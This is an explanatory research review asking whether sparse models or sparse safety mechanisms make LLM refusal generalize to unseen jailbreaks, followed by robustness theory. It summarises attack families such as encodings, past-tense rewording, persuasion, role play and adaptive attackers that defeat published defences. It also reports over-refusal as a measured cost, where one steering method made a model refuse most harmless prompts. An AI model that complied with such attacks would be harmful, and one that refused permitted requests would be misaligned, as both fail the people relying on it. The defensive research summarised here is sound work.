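# Does Sparsity Make Refusal Generalize to Unseen Attacks?

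## Refusal, unseen attacks and the kinds of sparsity

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers pretrain it on a very large body of text, which gives it most of its knowledge and skill, and then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples so that it follows instructions. Because the pretraining text includes material on fraud, weapons and hacking, developers also use refusal training, which is fine-tuning that teaches the model to decline requests it classifies as harmful. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a safety-trained model comply with a harmful request.

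Refusal usually works on requests that resemble the training data but often fails on unseen attacks, meaning attack families absent from the data that developers used to train or select the safety mechanism. One hypothesis is that sparser models, or sparser safety mechanisms inside a model, refuse unseen attacks more reliably. This reasoning comes from statistics, where a model with fewer free parameters has less room to memorise incidental details of its training examples. But "sparse" has at least five meanings in this literature, and a result about one may not apply to another.

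### Why refusal training misses new attacks

The simplest form of refusal training is supervised fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with short refusals, mixed with helpful answers to ordinary requests so that the model keeps answering them. Developers often add reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer, and sometimes adversarial training, which puts known attacks into the training data. No dataset can hold every wording of every harmful request. The model must therefore generalize from a few examples per type of harm, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion point out in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024).

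*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the standard account of how that generalization fails, describing two failure modes. In the first, competing objectives, a prompt makes the model's training to follow instructions conflict with its training to be safe. In the second, mismatched generalization, a prompt draws on a skill that the model learned in pretraining but that safety training never covered, so the model uses the skill without the caution. The clearest example is encoded text. GPT-4 had learned a common text encoding in pretraining, and it gave harmful answers to 34% of 32 harmful requests when they were encoded, compared with 3% when they were in plain English. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, gave harmful answers to only 3% of the encoded requests, mostly because it could not read them.

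Protection against one family of attacks did not extend to the next. A role-play attack that worked on GPT-4 for 75% of the requests never worked on Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role play, but combinations of simple techniques still succeeded against Claude on more than 80%. Wei and colleagues concluded that a safety mechanism has to be as sophisticated as the model it protects, a condition they call safety-capability parity. This is a reason to doubt simpler mechanisms, which may miss harm in a form that the model understands. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) treats the same failure, mismatched generalization, as overfitting to patterns in the training data. On that view simpler mechanisms could help, because restricting a model is the textbook treatment for overfitting.

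Encodings are unusual inputs, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion found a similar failure when they put harmful requests in the past tense. They used a second model to rephrase each of 100 requests up to 20 times, and counted an attack as successful if any version obtained a harmful answer. The success rate against GPT-4o rose from 1% to 88% with GPT-4 as the judge, and from 1% to 65% with Llama-3 70B as the judge. A single rephrasing per request succeeded 57% of the time. GPT-4o's much better resistance to an older attack did not extend to this one. The older attack, which appends an optimised string of characters, worked 47% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% of the time on GPT-4o.

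### How far refusal reaches in current models

Developers have since replaced all of those models, and the current ones refuse almost all plain harmful requests. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) set aside two standard prompt collections because attack success on undefended models was already only 0.7% and 2.2%.

Systems differ greatly in how well they resist attacks. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four frontier systems and estimated what an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.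 In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (November 2026), Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine found that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% under one attack. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which uses private test items, a single attempt has a 1.4% chance of obtaining help with chemical weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance from Gemini 4 Neon.

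Some of the improvement is recent and fast. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. The institute also found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested.

It is unclear from these figures how far refusal training itself generalizes. A commercial system may combine it with filters on inputs and outputs and with monitors that check the model's reasoning, and an outside tester usually cannot tell which layer stopped an attack. The tester also cannot tell whether the attack was unseen, because developers rarely disclose which attacks they trained on.

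A controlled experiment avoids both problems. In *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) did their own refusal training on the pretrained version of Llama-3.1-8B, using 5,000 harmful requests with direct refusals and 30,000 helpful examples. With Llama-Guard-3-8B as judge, the attack success rate was 3.5% on plain harmful requests, the in-distribution case. On four attack families absent from the training data, it was 45.5% (templates from the web), 58% (ciphers), 50% (past tense) and 92% (persuasion). The gap remained in a 70-billion-parameter version, which had a rate of 1.5% in-distribution and between 40% and 94.5% on the unseen families.

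To explain the gap, Wang and colleagues borrow a bound from the theory of domain adaptation, here in informal form:

error on new data ≤ error on training data + distance between the two in the model's internal representation + a constant

Refusal training makes the first term small. The second term stays large if the model represents a disguised harmful request differently from a plain one. In a two-dimensional projection of the model's activations, the unseen attacks were mixed in among harmless requests. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a sign of shortcuts, because a direct refusal is so easy to learn that the model can attach it to superficial cues. The projection is suggestive evidence at best, since it shows where the requests lie but does not identify the cues.

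### Remedies other than sparsity

More data of the same kind helps little. Wang and colleagues increased the number of harmful requests from 800 to 5,000 and also used more helpful examples. Attack success on the 8-billion-parameter model fell from 66% to 50% for past-tense requests but rose by 8 to 14 percentage points for the other three attack families.

Training on examples of the attack itself does work, but it increases over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on a mixture of past-tense requests with refusals and ordinary conversations. With 2% refusals in the mixture, past-tense attack success fell from 74% to 24%, and over-refusal rose from 3% to 6%. With 5%, attack success fell to zero, and over-refusal rose to 22%. The past tense was no longer an unseen family of attacks after this training, so the result shows that a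 known gap can be closed but not whether the training helps against other attacks.

The natural extension is to train on many families of attack at once, though most of the evidence comes from training that lacked this variety. R2D2, a model trained adversarially against optimised character strings, gave harmful answers to 98% of requests under the past-tense attack. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports the same weakness for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Adversarial training stayed brittle there when its examples covered too few strategies.

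Another remedy is to train for invariance directly. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) paired about 100 harmful requests with disguised versions. They trained each model so that, at the last few tokens before the answer, its internal activations on the disguised request matched the original model's activations on the plain one. An attacker program trained against each model succeeded nearly every time without the defence, but with the defence it almost never succeeded on three of the five models. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by a few points. This is good evidence that the training makes refusal generalize more widely, although the training pairs and the attacker's prompts were both fluent rewordings. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal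 Capability Degradation* (2026) reports a weaker test, in which the requests were new but the attack format was the same as in training.

Teaching a model to reason about safety before it answers also extends refusal, but unevenly. When Wang and colleagues replaced direct refusals with step-by-step reasoning that ends in a refusal, attack success on the four unseen families fell to 4%, 0%, 17% and 44%. A fifth family, in which a second model repeatedly rewrites the request, still succeeded 68% of the time. The past-tense attack also worked on OpenAI's early reasoning models. The GPT-4 judge rated it successful on 84% of requests to o1-mini and 78% to o1-preview, though Andriushchenko and Flammarion note that the answers were often less specific than those of other models. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) found that models that learn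 safety reasoning from a stronger model can keep some of the base model's unsafe behaviours.

### Five things called sparsity

Sparsity would have to add something to these remedies, and what it could add depends on what is sparse.

| Name | What is few | What may still be dense |
|---|---|---|
| Weight sparsity | Weights that are not zero | The activity of the weights that remain |
| Expert sparsity | Sub-networks ("experts") that process each token in a mixture-of-experts model | The weights inside every expert |
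| Feature sparsity | Active features in a description of the model's internal activations | The model that the features describe |
| Localized refusal | Components on which refusal depends | Everything else in the model |
| Sparse intervention | Components that a safety method alters | The mechanism that produces refusal |

Weight sparsity usually comes from pruning, which sets selected weights of a trained model to zero. Feature sparsity usually comes from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that represents a model's activations with a few active features from a large dictionary. Experiments on pruned language models therefore test weight sparsity, while experiments on harm detectors that use a few SAE features test feature sparsity in a model that may be unpruned.

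A model can be dense in one sense and sparse in another. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) studied Phi-3 Mini, a small dense model that uses every weight to process every token and has no experts to choose among. They trained an SAE on the activations of one layer. It describes each token with 32 active features out of 24,576, about 0.13% of the dictionary. They then steered the model, which means changing its behaviour by altering activations while it runs, by holding a single feature at a high value. Phi-3 Mini is therefore fully dense in its weights and experts but very sparse in its features, and the intervention is as sparse as possible because it targets only one feature. Whether refusal itself is localized is a separate question, and the experiment gives a reason to doubt it, since O'Brien and colleagues found at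 least five features that could each influence refusal.

### The hypothesis as a measurable claim

The hypothesis becomes testable once it names two quantities and two conditions. Attack success rate is the share of attack prompts that obtain harmful content, as scored by a stated judge. For any system, let the generalization gap be:

gap = attack success on unseen families − attack success in distribution

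The claim is that the gap is smaller in the sparser system than in its dense counterpart when capability and over-refusal are equal. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, plain refusal training averaged 61.4% over the four unseen families, a gap of about 58 points. Reasoning before refusal reduced the gap to about 16 points. To support the claim, a sparse method would need to show a similar reduction relative to a dense counterpart.

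Any comparison needs the two levels as well as the gap between them, because the gap alone can mislead. A model that complies with everything has a gap of zero. In a less extreme case from practice, the past-tense attack raised the attack success rate from 23% to 98% on R2D2 and from 1% to 88% on GPT-4o. R2D2 had the smaller gap, but it refused less often both with and without the attack.

Equal capability matters because a damaged model can look safe. GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted encoded requests because it could not read them, and a heavily pruned model might resist a complicated jailbreak for the same reason. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that capability accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in jailbreak resistance across frontier models (R² = 0.097). But that figure comes from comparing separately developed products, so it doesn't show that capability matters as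 little when half of a single model's weights are removed.

Equal over-refusal matters because a model that refuses everything defeats every attack. Phi-3 Mini illustrates both conditions. At the stronger of the two settings that O'Brien and colleagues chose for their main tests, its refusal of unsafe prompts on one benchmark rose from 58% to 96%, which would look like a large success on its own. But its refusal of safe prompts on the same benchmark rose from 6% to 68%, and its accuracy on MMLU fell from 68.8% to 36.0%. Some public evaluations now account for the trade-off. For example, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that scores refusal of harmful requests together with answers to harmless ones.

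Detectors need a different measure because they return a score instead of an answer. The usual one is AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one; 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. AUROC summarises performance over all possible thresholds, but a deployed detector uses only one, so a detector with a high AUROC can still raise too many false alarms at the threshold that catches most attacks.

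Even a plain attack success rate is harder to compare than it looks. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that the number of attempts can swamp everything else: a prompt with a 1% chance of success on one try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The judge is a second source of error. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

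TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags and FPR the share of acceptable answers that it flags by mistake. In one of their examples, two systems have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured rates come out at 60% and 46%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on each. This is a live danger in comparisons of sparse and dense models. Pruning can change how fluently a model writes, and a judge may misread broken text as harmful or as safe.

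### Held-out tests and adaptive attacks

A held-out test keeps some attack families out of training, then measures how often they succeed. This estimates the average success rate of attacks chosen without looking at the defence. An adaptive attack is designed against the particular defence under test, to find the highest success rate possible. The average can be low even when the maximum is high, so passing a held-out test is only modest evidence for a mechanism. Failing on a held-out family is strong evidence against it, because a single successful attack proves that the maximum is high.

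Defences that stop one set of attacks can fail against attacks tuned to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had near-zero attack success in their original evaluations. When the attacks were tuned to each defence, success exceeded 90% against most of them. One of the defences was Circuit Breakers, a training method that diverts a model's internal activations on harmful requests. The four families of attack that Wang and colleagues used for their unseen tests succeeded on only 0% to 4% of prompts against a model trained this way. Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an attacker that succeeded against the same method on 100% of a standard set of harmful requests.

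Fixed tests can also rank defences in the wrong order, which is worse for a comparison than a uniform error. Shah and colleagues compared two versions of consistency training on GPT-OSS-20B as defences against prompt injection. On one fixed benchmark, 4.4% of attacks succeeded after training on outputs and 29.6% after training on activations. Against an adaptive attacker on a different benchmark, the rates were 57.4% and 37.0%. A sparse mechanism could likewise beat a dense one on a held-out attack family but lose to it against adaptive attackers.

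Part of the extra strength of adaptive attacks comes from repeated attempts. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, a fixed prompt set elicited 33 of 100 harmful behaviours from the undefended model, and the defence cut this by two thirds, to 11. An adaptive attacker with ten attempts elicited 72, and the defence cut this by only one third, to 48. An attacker that never saw the model's replies did nearly as well, with 70 and 41, so feedback from the target added fairly little. A test of sparsity that allows one attempt per request would miss most of this extra strength.

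An adaptive test is also limited, because its result depends on the attacker's skill and budget. On a subset of the defences that Nasr and colleagues examined, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human participants, taken together, succeeded in every case. A mechanism may therefore survive an adaptive attack only because the attack was poor. To compare a sparse system with a dense one, the attacker has to tune the attack to each separately and spend the same effort on both. An attack developed on the dense model and replayed against the sparse one is a fixed test of the sparse model.

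## Theory: how far a sparse model can be pushed before it errs

The theory of how sparsity affects resistance to attack is older than refusal training and deals with simpler systems. Theorists usually treat an input as a list of numbers to which an attacker adds a small disturbance, and they study how large the disturbance must be before the model gives a wrong answer. A model that withstands larger disturbances is more robust.

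How far a sparse model can be pushed before it errs depends on how one measures the size of the change to its input. The L2 norm of a list of numbers is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is ordinary distance. The L1 norm is the sum of their absolute values. The L∞ norm is the largest absolute value, so an attacker limited to an L∞ norm of 0.1 may change every number in the input by up to 0.1. A sparse model can do well against an attacker limited in one norm and badly against an attacker limited in another.

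### The L1 penalty as protection against disturbance

The clearest theoretical case for sparsity comes from linear regression, which predicts a target as a weighted sum of features. Let X be a table with one row per example and one column per feature, y the targets, and w the weights. The Lasso, a standard method for sparse regression, chooses the weights that minimise the prediction error plus a multiple of the L1 norm of w. This penalty sets many weights to exactly zero.

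Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, proved that the same weights solve a problem that makes no reference to sparsity. In that problem an adversary may add a disturbance δᵢ to each column i of the table, up to an L2 size of cᵢ. The statistician picks the weights whose worst-case error is smallest:

minimise over w the largest possible ‖y − (X + Δ)w‖₂, where Δ has columns δᵢ with ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ cᵢ

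The proof is short. For any fixed weights, the disturbance changes the vector of errors, y − Xw, by −Σ wᵢδᵢ. By the triangle inequality, this can lengthen the vector by at most Σ cᵢ|wᵢ|. The adversary can reach that limit by pointing every column's disturbance along the current error vector, with whichever sign increases the error. The worst case is therefore exactly

‖y − Xw‖₂ + Σ cᵢ|wᵢ|

If every feature has the same budget c, the second term is c times the L1 norm of the weights, which is the Lasso penalty. (The usual Lasso squares the error, but this changes only the size of the penalty that leads to a given solution.) For example, with weights of 3, 0 and −1 and a budget of 0.1, the adversary can add 0.4 to the error. The second feature adds nothing because its weight is zero, and Xu and colleagues show that the solution stays optimal even if the adversary gets a larger budget for such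 features. The textbook *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) includes the equivalence as a theorem.

The equivalence also explains why the Lasso discards features. Xu and colleagues prove that a feature can receive zero weight if some disturbance within the budget would make it irrelevant. An adversary can easily do this to a feature that is only weakly related to the target, so the safest weight for it is zero.

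These results do not show that sparse models are robust in general. Xu and colleagues also prove more generally that every penalty based on a norm protects against some set of disturbances. Ridge regression, which penalises the L2 norm and shrinks weights without setting them to zero, protects against an adversary who is limited only in the total disturbance to the whole table. The L1 penalty suits an adversary who can disturb every feature independently, so choosing a penalty means guessing which kind of attacker the model will face.

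The adversary in this theorem also disturbs the training data one column at a time, whereas a jailbreak changes a new input. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) studies a closer case, in which the adversary shifts each training example by up to δ. The worst-case error on each example then grows by δ times the dual norm of the weights, which is the most that a shift of size 1 can change the prediction. The dual norm is the L1 norm when the shift is bounded in L∞, and the L2 norm when it is bounded in L2. Training against L∞ shifts, which can change every coordinate slightly, therefore favours sparse weights. On data from 442 diabetes patients with ten features each, the resulting weights were almost indistinguishable from the Lasso's. Training against L2 shifts gave weights much like those of ridge regression.

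### Why a sparse algorithm cannot be stable

In the same 2008 paper, Xu and colleagues prove that the Lasso, though robust, is not uniformly stable. A learning algorithm is uniformly stable if removing any one training example changes its loss on any test point by at most a small amount, which should shrink as the training set grows. For ridge regression this amount shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of training examples, but for the Lasso it need not shrink at all.

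The proof uses a data set in which every feature appears twice. The Lasso can put all of its weight on the first copies or all of it on the second copies, because both choices have the same error and penalty. Suppose we add one example with a target of zero, in which the first copies are all zero and the second copies are not. Weights on the first copies predict this example perfectly, so they are optimal for the enlarged data set. Without the example, weights on the second copies are also optimal, but they may predict it badly. A single example can thus change a prediction by as much as the algorithm's largest possible error on such a point. Ridge regression avoids this problem because its penalty is smallest when the two copies share the weight, so the two choices are not tied.

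This is a worst case, since it needs exact duplicates and an unlucky choice between tied solutions. But *Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2012) extends the result beyond the Lasso to sparse algorithms in general.

The two theorems are compatible because the robustness theorem concerns changes to the features, while the stability theorem concerns the removal of an example from the training set. In the first case, an adversary disturbs the features within a budget, and the worst case can be computed for any given weights. In the second, the algorithm chooses new weights after the example is removed. Weights on the first copies and weights on the second copies withstand bounded disturbances equally well, but removing one example can change which of them the algorithm returns.

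The same thing could happen in refusal training. If two cues identify the harmful requests in the training data equally well, a sparse mechanism may rely on only one of them, and a small change in the data may determine which. An attack that hides one of the cues would then succeed against one model and fail against another trained on nearly the same data. A comparison of sparse and dense refusal therefore needs several training runs of each.

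### A worked example with 100 features

For a linear classifier, anyone can calculate exactly how far an attacker must push. Suppose that the classifier computes a score w·x, the weighted sum of the input's features, and labels a request harmful if the score is positive. A push of size r changes the score by at most r times the dual norm of w. The smallest push that brings the input to the decision boundary is therefore

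distance to the boundary = |w·x| / (dual norm of w)

If a harmful request has 100 features, a dense rule uses all of them, while a sparse rule might give the first feature a weight of 1 and ignore the rest.

In the first case, all 100 features carry signal. Each has the value 1, and the dense rule gives each a weight of 1. The dense rule's score is 100, the L2 norm of its weights is √100 = 10, and their L1 norm is 100. It withstands an L2 push of up to 100/10 = 10, or a change of up to 100/100 = 1 in every coordinate. The sparse rule has a score of 1 and both norms equal to 1, so it withstands an L2 push of up to 1, or a change of up to 1 in every coordinate.

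In the second case, only the first feature carries signal, with a value of 1, and the other 99 features are zero. The dense rule gives the first feature a weight of 1 and each of the others a weight of 0.1, perhaps because they happened to correlate with harm in its training data. Its score is 1, the L2 norm of its weights is √(1 + 99 × 0.01) ≈ 1.41, and their L1 norm is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9.

| Signal | Rule | Score | L2 push withstood | Change per coordinate withstood |
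|---|---|---|---|---|
| In all 100 features | Dense | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| In all 100 features | Sparse | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| In the first feature only | Dense | 1 | 0.71 | 0.09 |
| In the first feature only | Sparse | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Sparsity makes the L2 push needed to cause an error ten times smaller when the ignored features carried signal. When they carried none, it makes the per-coordinate change needed about eleven times larger, because an attacker who can change every coordinate slightly can exploit the combined effect of a dense model's 99 small, useless weights.

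Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, prove a general version for classifiers that are equally accurate on two equally common classes. Their bound on accuracy under per-coordinate attack has the L1 norm of the weights in its denominator, which favours sparse weights. The average L2 distance to the boundary has the L2 norm in its denominator, and they find no general link between this distance and sparsity. For some data, the dense rule is nearly the best possible against L2 attacks.

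Whether pruning helps a linear rule thus depends on which weights it removes. In the second case, deleting the 99 small weights only helps. In the first case, deleting half of the dense rule's weights reduces the L2 push it withstands from 10 to about 7.1 and leaves the per-coordinate push it withstands at 1.

### Smooth fitting needs many parameters

Neural networks are nonlinear and can memorise their training data, which creates a different argument against small models. The usual measure of their sensitivity is the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in the output to the change in the input that caused it. A small constant means the model is smooth, so a small change in the input cannot change the output by much.

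Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower limit on this constant. If a model with p parameters fits n examples in d dimensions more closely than the noise in the labels should allow, then with high probability, up to logarithmic factors,

Lipschitz constant ≥ (ε/σ) × √(nd/p)

where σ² is the noise level and ε is the amount by which the training error falls below it. About n parameters are enough to fit n examples, but fitting them smoothly takes about nd.

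The counting argument assumes random labels, each +1 or −1, and starts with one fixed function whose Lipschitz constant is L. In many high-dimensional distributions, a smooth function has nearly the same value on almost all inputs, a property called isoperimetry. The probability that the function matches all n random labels is therefore at most about exp(−nd/L²). For N such functions, the probability that at least one fits is at most N × exp(−nd/L²), which is negligible unless log N is at least about nd/L². A model with p parameters behaves roughly like a collection with log N = p, so fitting the labels requires L to be at least about √(nd/p).

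Bubeck and Sellke also derive a version of the limit for sparse weights, in which the number of non-zero weights, times a logarithmic factor, replaces p. Pruning a network to a tenth of its weights would raise the lower limit on its sensitivity by a factor of about √10, or 3.2. Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, does not avoid the limit, but stopping training before the model fits the noise might.

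The limit also depends on how the developer prunes. *No Free Prune* (Kumar, Luo and Sellke, 2024) replaces the parameter count with an effective count, which is the number of non-zero weights plus the information that the pattern of zeros contains about the training data. If a developer prunes a network before training, without looking at the data, the effective count is just the number of non-zero weights. Training the full network and then choosing which weights to keep raises the effective count, because the choice depends on the data. Two equally sparse networks can therefore have different limits, and the limit for a model pruned after training is less strict than its number of non-zero weights alone implies.

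The law assumes noisy labels, a model that fits some of the noise, weights of bounded size, sensitivity measured in L2, and isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) removes the last assumption, but its general bound loses the factor of d, as Peter (2026) explains in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*. Peter proves that a weaker form of concentration than isoperimetry is enough for the original rate if the model's complexity, roughly its parameter count times a logarithm, is at most 61 times the number of examples. Above that limit, his bound weakens.

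The law rules out small models that fit noise and are still smooth, but it does not guarantee that large models are smooth. Peter cites a random-features regression model that stays fragile however many parameters it has.

A rough calculation suggests that the law barely constrains refusal training. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 35,000 examples, which is about 230,000 parameters per example and far outside Peter's condition. Ignoring constants and logarithms, Bubeck and Sellke's limit exceeds 1 only if the data have more than 230,000 effective dimensions, or 23,000 after pruning 90% of the weights. A limit below about 1 adds no constraint, because any function that separates two labels on inputs of unit size must vary by roughly that much. Bubeck and Sellke cite estimates of slightly over 10 dimensions for handwritten digits and about 40 for photographs. Prompts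 may have many more, but a pruned language model probably still has more than enough parameters to fit a refusal data set smoothly. The law could matter for pretraining, which uses vastly more text, but a model trained only once on most of that text has less opportunity to memorise its noise.

### Compression can concentrate sensitivity

*On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) describes a more direct way for compression to hurt robustness, without memorised noise. Each layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. The matrix stretches inputs more in some directions than in others, and the amounts of stretch are its singular values. A layer is compressible if a few neurons, or a few singular values, account for nearly all of its total weight, so a developer can delete the rest with little effect on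 its output. But a compressible layer is very sensitive to changes in its input along the remaining directions.

Suppose a layer's matrix has 100 singular values whose squares add up to 100. If they are all equal, each is 1, and no push grows as it passes through. If one accounts for the whole total, it is 10, and an attacker who can search for the worst direction will find the one in which a push grows tenfold.

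The general bound for one layer is

largest stretch ≤ (1 − ε)/(1 − β) × (√h / k) × F

Here h is the width of the layer, k is the number of dominant singular values, and ε is the remaining values' share of the total. The term β measures how far the smallest dominant value is below the largest, and F is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. If F stays the same, a smaller k raises the bound. Barsbey and colleagues multiply such bounds across layers and correct for how closely the sensitive directions of neighbouring layers align. The result limits how much an attack of a given size can increase the model's loss.

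This is an upper bound, so a higher value allows for fragility but doesn't prove it. The evidence that the effect is real comes from experiments. Barsbey and colleagues varied the rank of a small network and found a correlation of 0.947 between the bound and the measured loss of robustness. Larger image classifiers also showed the predicted trend.

The analysis covers structured compression, which concentrates weight in whole neurons or in a few directions. Scattered zeros may act differently, because the companion bound for neurons under per-coordinate attacks rises with fewer dominant neurons but falls with fewer dominant weights within each neuron. Removing whole neurons and removing individual weights can therefore change robustness in opposite directions, even at the same overall weight sparsity.

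Guo and colleagues had earlier reached a more favourable conclusion for deep networks. In their theorem, each weight is deleted independently at random, and the expected bound on the network's sensitivity falls as more weights are deleted. The results differ mostly because Guo and colleagues leave the surviving weights unchanged, so the network's total weight shrinks, whereas Barsbey and colleagues hold that total constant. Lower sensitivity also doesn't necessarily make a model more robust. The guaranteed safe distance is the margin between the model's scores for the right and wrong answers, divided by the sensitivity, and deleting weights can shrink the margin faster than the sensitivity. In the first case with 100 features, halving the number of weights reduced the score from 100 to 50 but the L2 norm only from 10 to 7.1.

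Barsbey and colleagues predict that a network with a few very sensitive directions should be vulnerable to universal adversarial examples, in which a single change causes errors when applied to many different inputs. Their image experiments confirmed this for compressible networks, but not for networks whose weights were merely larger. If the effect carries over to language models, structured pruning could make universal jailbreaks easier to find, even if the model seems to refuse individual rewordings of a harmful request as reliably as before.

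### From a numerical push to a rewritten prompt

All of these theorems limit the size of the numerical change an attacker can make, but jailbreaks have no such limit. A prompt consists of discrete tokens, which the model converts into lists of numbers, and an attacker may replace every token as long as the prompt still leads to the harmful content. Putting a request in the past tense changes a few words, while encoding it changes nearly every token, and no single limit on the size of the change describes both attacks.

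The theory fits best when someone alters the model's activations directly, as in steering, because that is a numerical change with a measurable size. Optimised character strings fit next best. The attacker leaves the request intact and searches for added tokens that move the model towards compliance, much as an image attacker searches for a sensitive direction, but the added tokens can move the activations a long way. Ciphers, persuasion and role play fit worst. Robustness to one sort of attack is weak evidence of robustness to another, as R2D2's failure against the past-tense attack showed.

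One could instead measure the push inside the model, as the distance between its activations on the plain request and on the rewritten one. The formula for distance to the boundary then applies exactly to any linear classifier on those activations. But it gives a guarantee only if rewriting moves the activations a short way, and the projection by Wang and colleagues, in which unseen attacks lay among harmless requests, suggests that rewriting often moves them far. Bubeck and Sellke note that their proof would work for other notions of distance wherever isoperimetry holds, but that realistic cases are hard to find. A law of robustness for jailbreaks would need a distance that puts a request close to all of its rewordings, and a proof that prompts are isoperimetric under that distance.

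In many jailbreaks, the rewording probably changes a few cues completely instead of changing all of them slightly. Such an attack gives different results in the 100-feature example. Suppose the rewrite removes the first feature. If all features carry signal, the dense rule's score falls from 100 to 99 and the sparse rule's falls from 1 to 0, so redundancy protects the dense rule. If only the first feature carries signal, both scores fall to zero. Now suppose the rewrite leaves the first feature alone and adds innocent-looking material that shifts the other 99 to −0.2. If only the first feature carries signal, the dense rule's score drops from 1 to −18.8 and it misses the attack, while the sparse rule's score stays at 1. Sparsity helps here only because the sparse rule happened to keep the one feature that the attacker could not change without giving up the request.

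## Theory: whether sparsity keeps the features that survive a shift

A sparse rule uses few features, so its performance on an unseen attack depends on which ones it keeps. Sparsity only limits how many features a learner keeps, so something else has to determine which. A feature is invariant if it predicts the label under every distribution, and spurious if it predicts the label only in the training data. For refusal, the purpose of a request is probably an invariant feature, and its wording is often a spurious one. If sparse learners tended to keep purpose and drop wording, their refusals would carry over to new wordings. The same hope led a Google DeepMind team to try sparse harm detectors.

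### Three cues for refusing

Suppose a model decides whether to refuse from three yes-or-no cues whose errors are independent, and harmful and harmless requests are equally common. Two cues track intent, and each is right 90% of the time on any kind of prompt. The third tracks wording and is right 95% of the time in training but only 40% under a new attack.

A sparse rule that may use only one cue picks the most accurate one, which is wording, and its accuracy falls from 95% to 40%. A dense rule takes a majority vote. The vote is right if both intent cues are right (0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases), or if exactly one of them is right (18%) and the wording cue is right too:

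accuracy of the vote = 0.81 + 0.18 × accuracy of the wording cue

The vote's accuracy therefore falls only from 98.1% to 88.2%. But if the wording cue is right just 85% of the time in training, the one-cue rule uses intent and is slightly more accurate than the vote under attack.

| Wording cue in training | Rule | Accuracy in training | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 95% of the time | One cue (wording) | 95% | 40% |
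| Right 95% of the time | Majority vote | 98.1% | 88.2% |
| Right 85% of the time | One cue (intent) | 90% | 90% |
| Right 85% of the time | Majority vote | 96.3% | 88.2% |

Sparsity goes from helping to hurting when the wording cue becomes more accurate in training than the intent cues, which are right 90% of the time here. Sparsity helps only if an invariant cue ranks first in the training data and the attack makes the wording cue right less than half of the time. At exactly half, the vote also scores 90%, and above half it scores higher than the sparse rule. Compared with the vote, the sparse rule gains 1.8 percentage points when it picks an intent cue and loses 48.2 when it picks the wording cue.

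The gain from sparsity is larger when spurious cues outnumber invariant ones. With two intent cues and three independent wording cues, each wording cue being right 85% of the time in training and 40% under attack, the accuracy of a vote of all five falls from 98.2% to 69.9%, while a single intent cue stays 90% accurate.

A dense rule can also fail as badly as a sparse one. A learner that weights the three original cues optimally for its training data will follow wording alone once wording is right more than 98.8% of the time, because wording then outweighs the two intent cues even when they agree. The dense and sparse rules would then both drop to 40%. Refusal training could come close to this threshold if nearly all of its harmful examples are bluntly worded.

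### Testing whether a feature is invariant

Accuracy on one data set cannot reveal which cue will survive a shift, but a comparison of several data sets might. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, divide the data into environments, which are groups of examples collected under different conditions. They assume that the direct causes of a target Y predict it in the same way everywhere:

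Y = Xγ + ε, with the same weights γ and the same distribution of the noise ε in every environment

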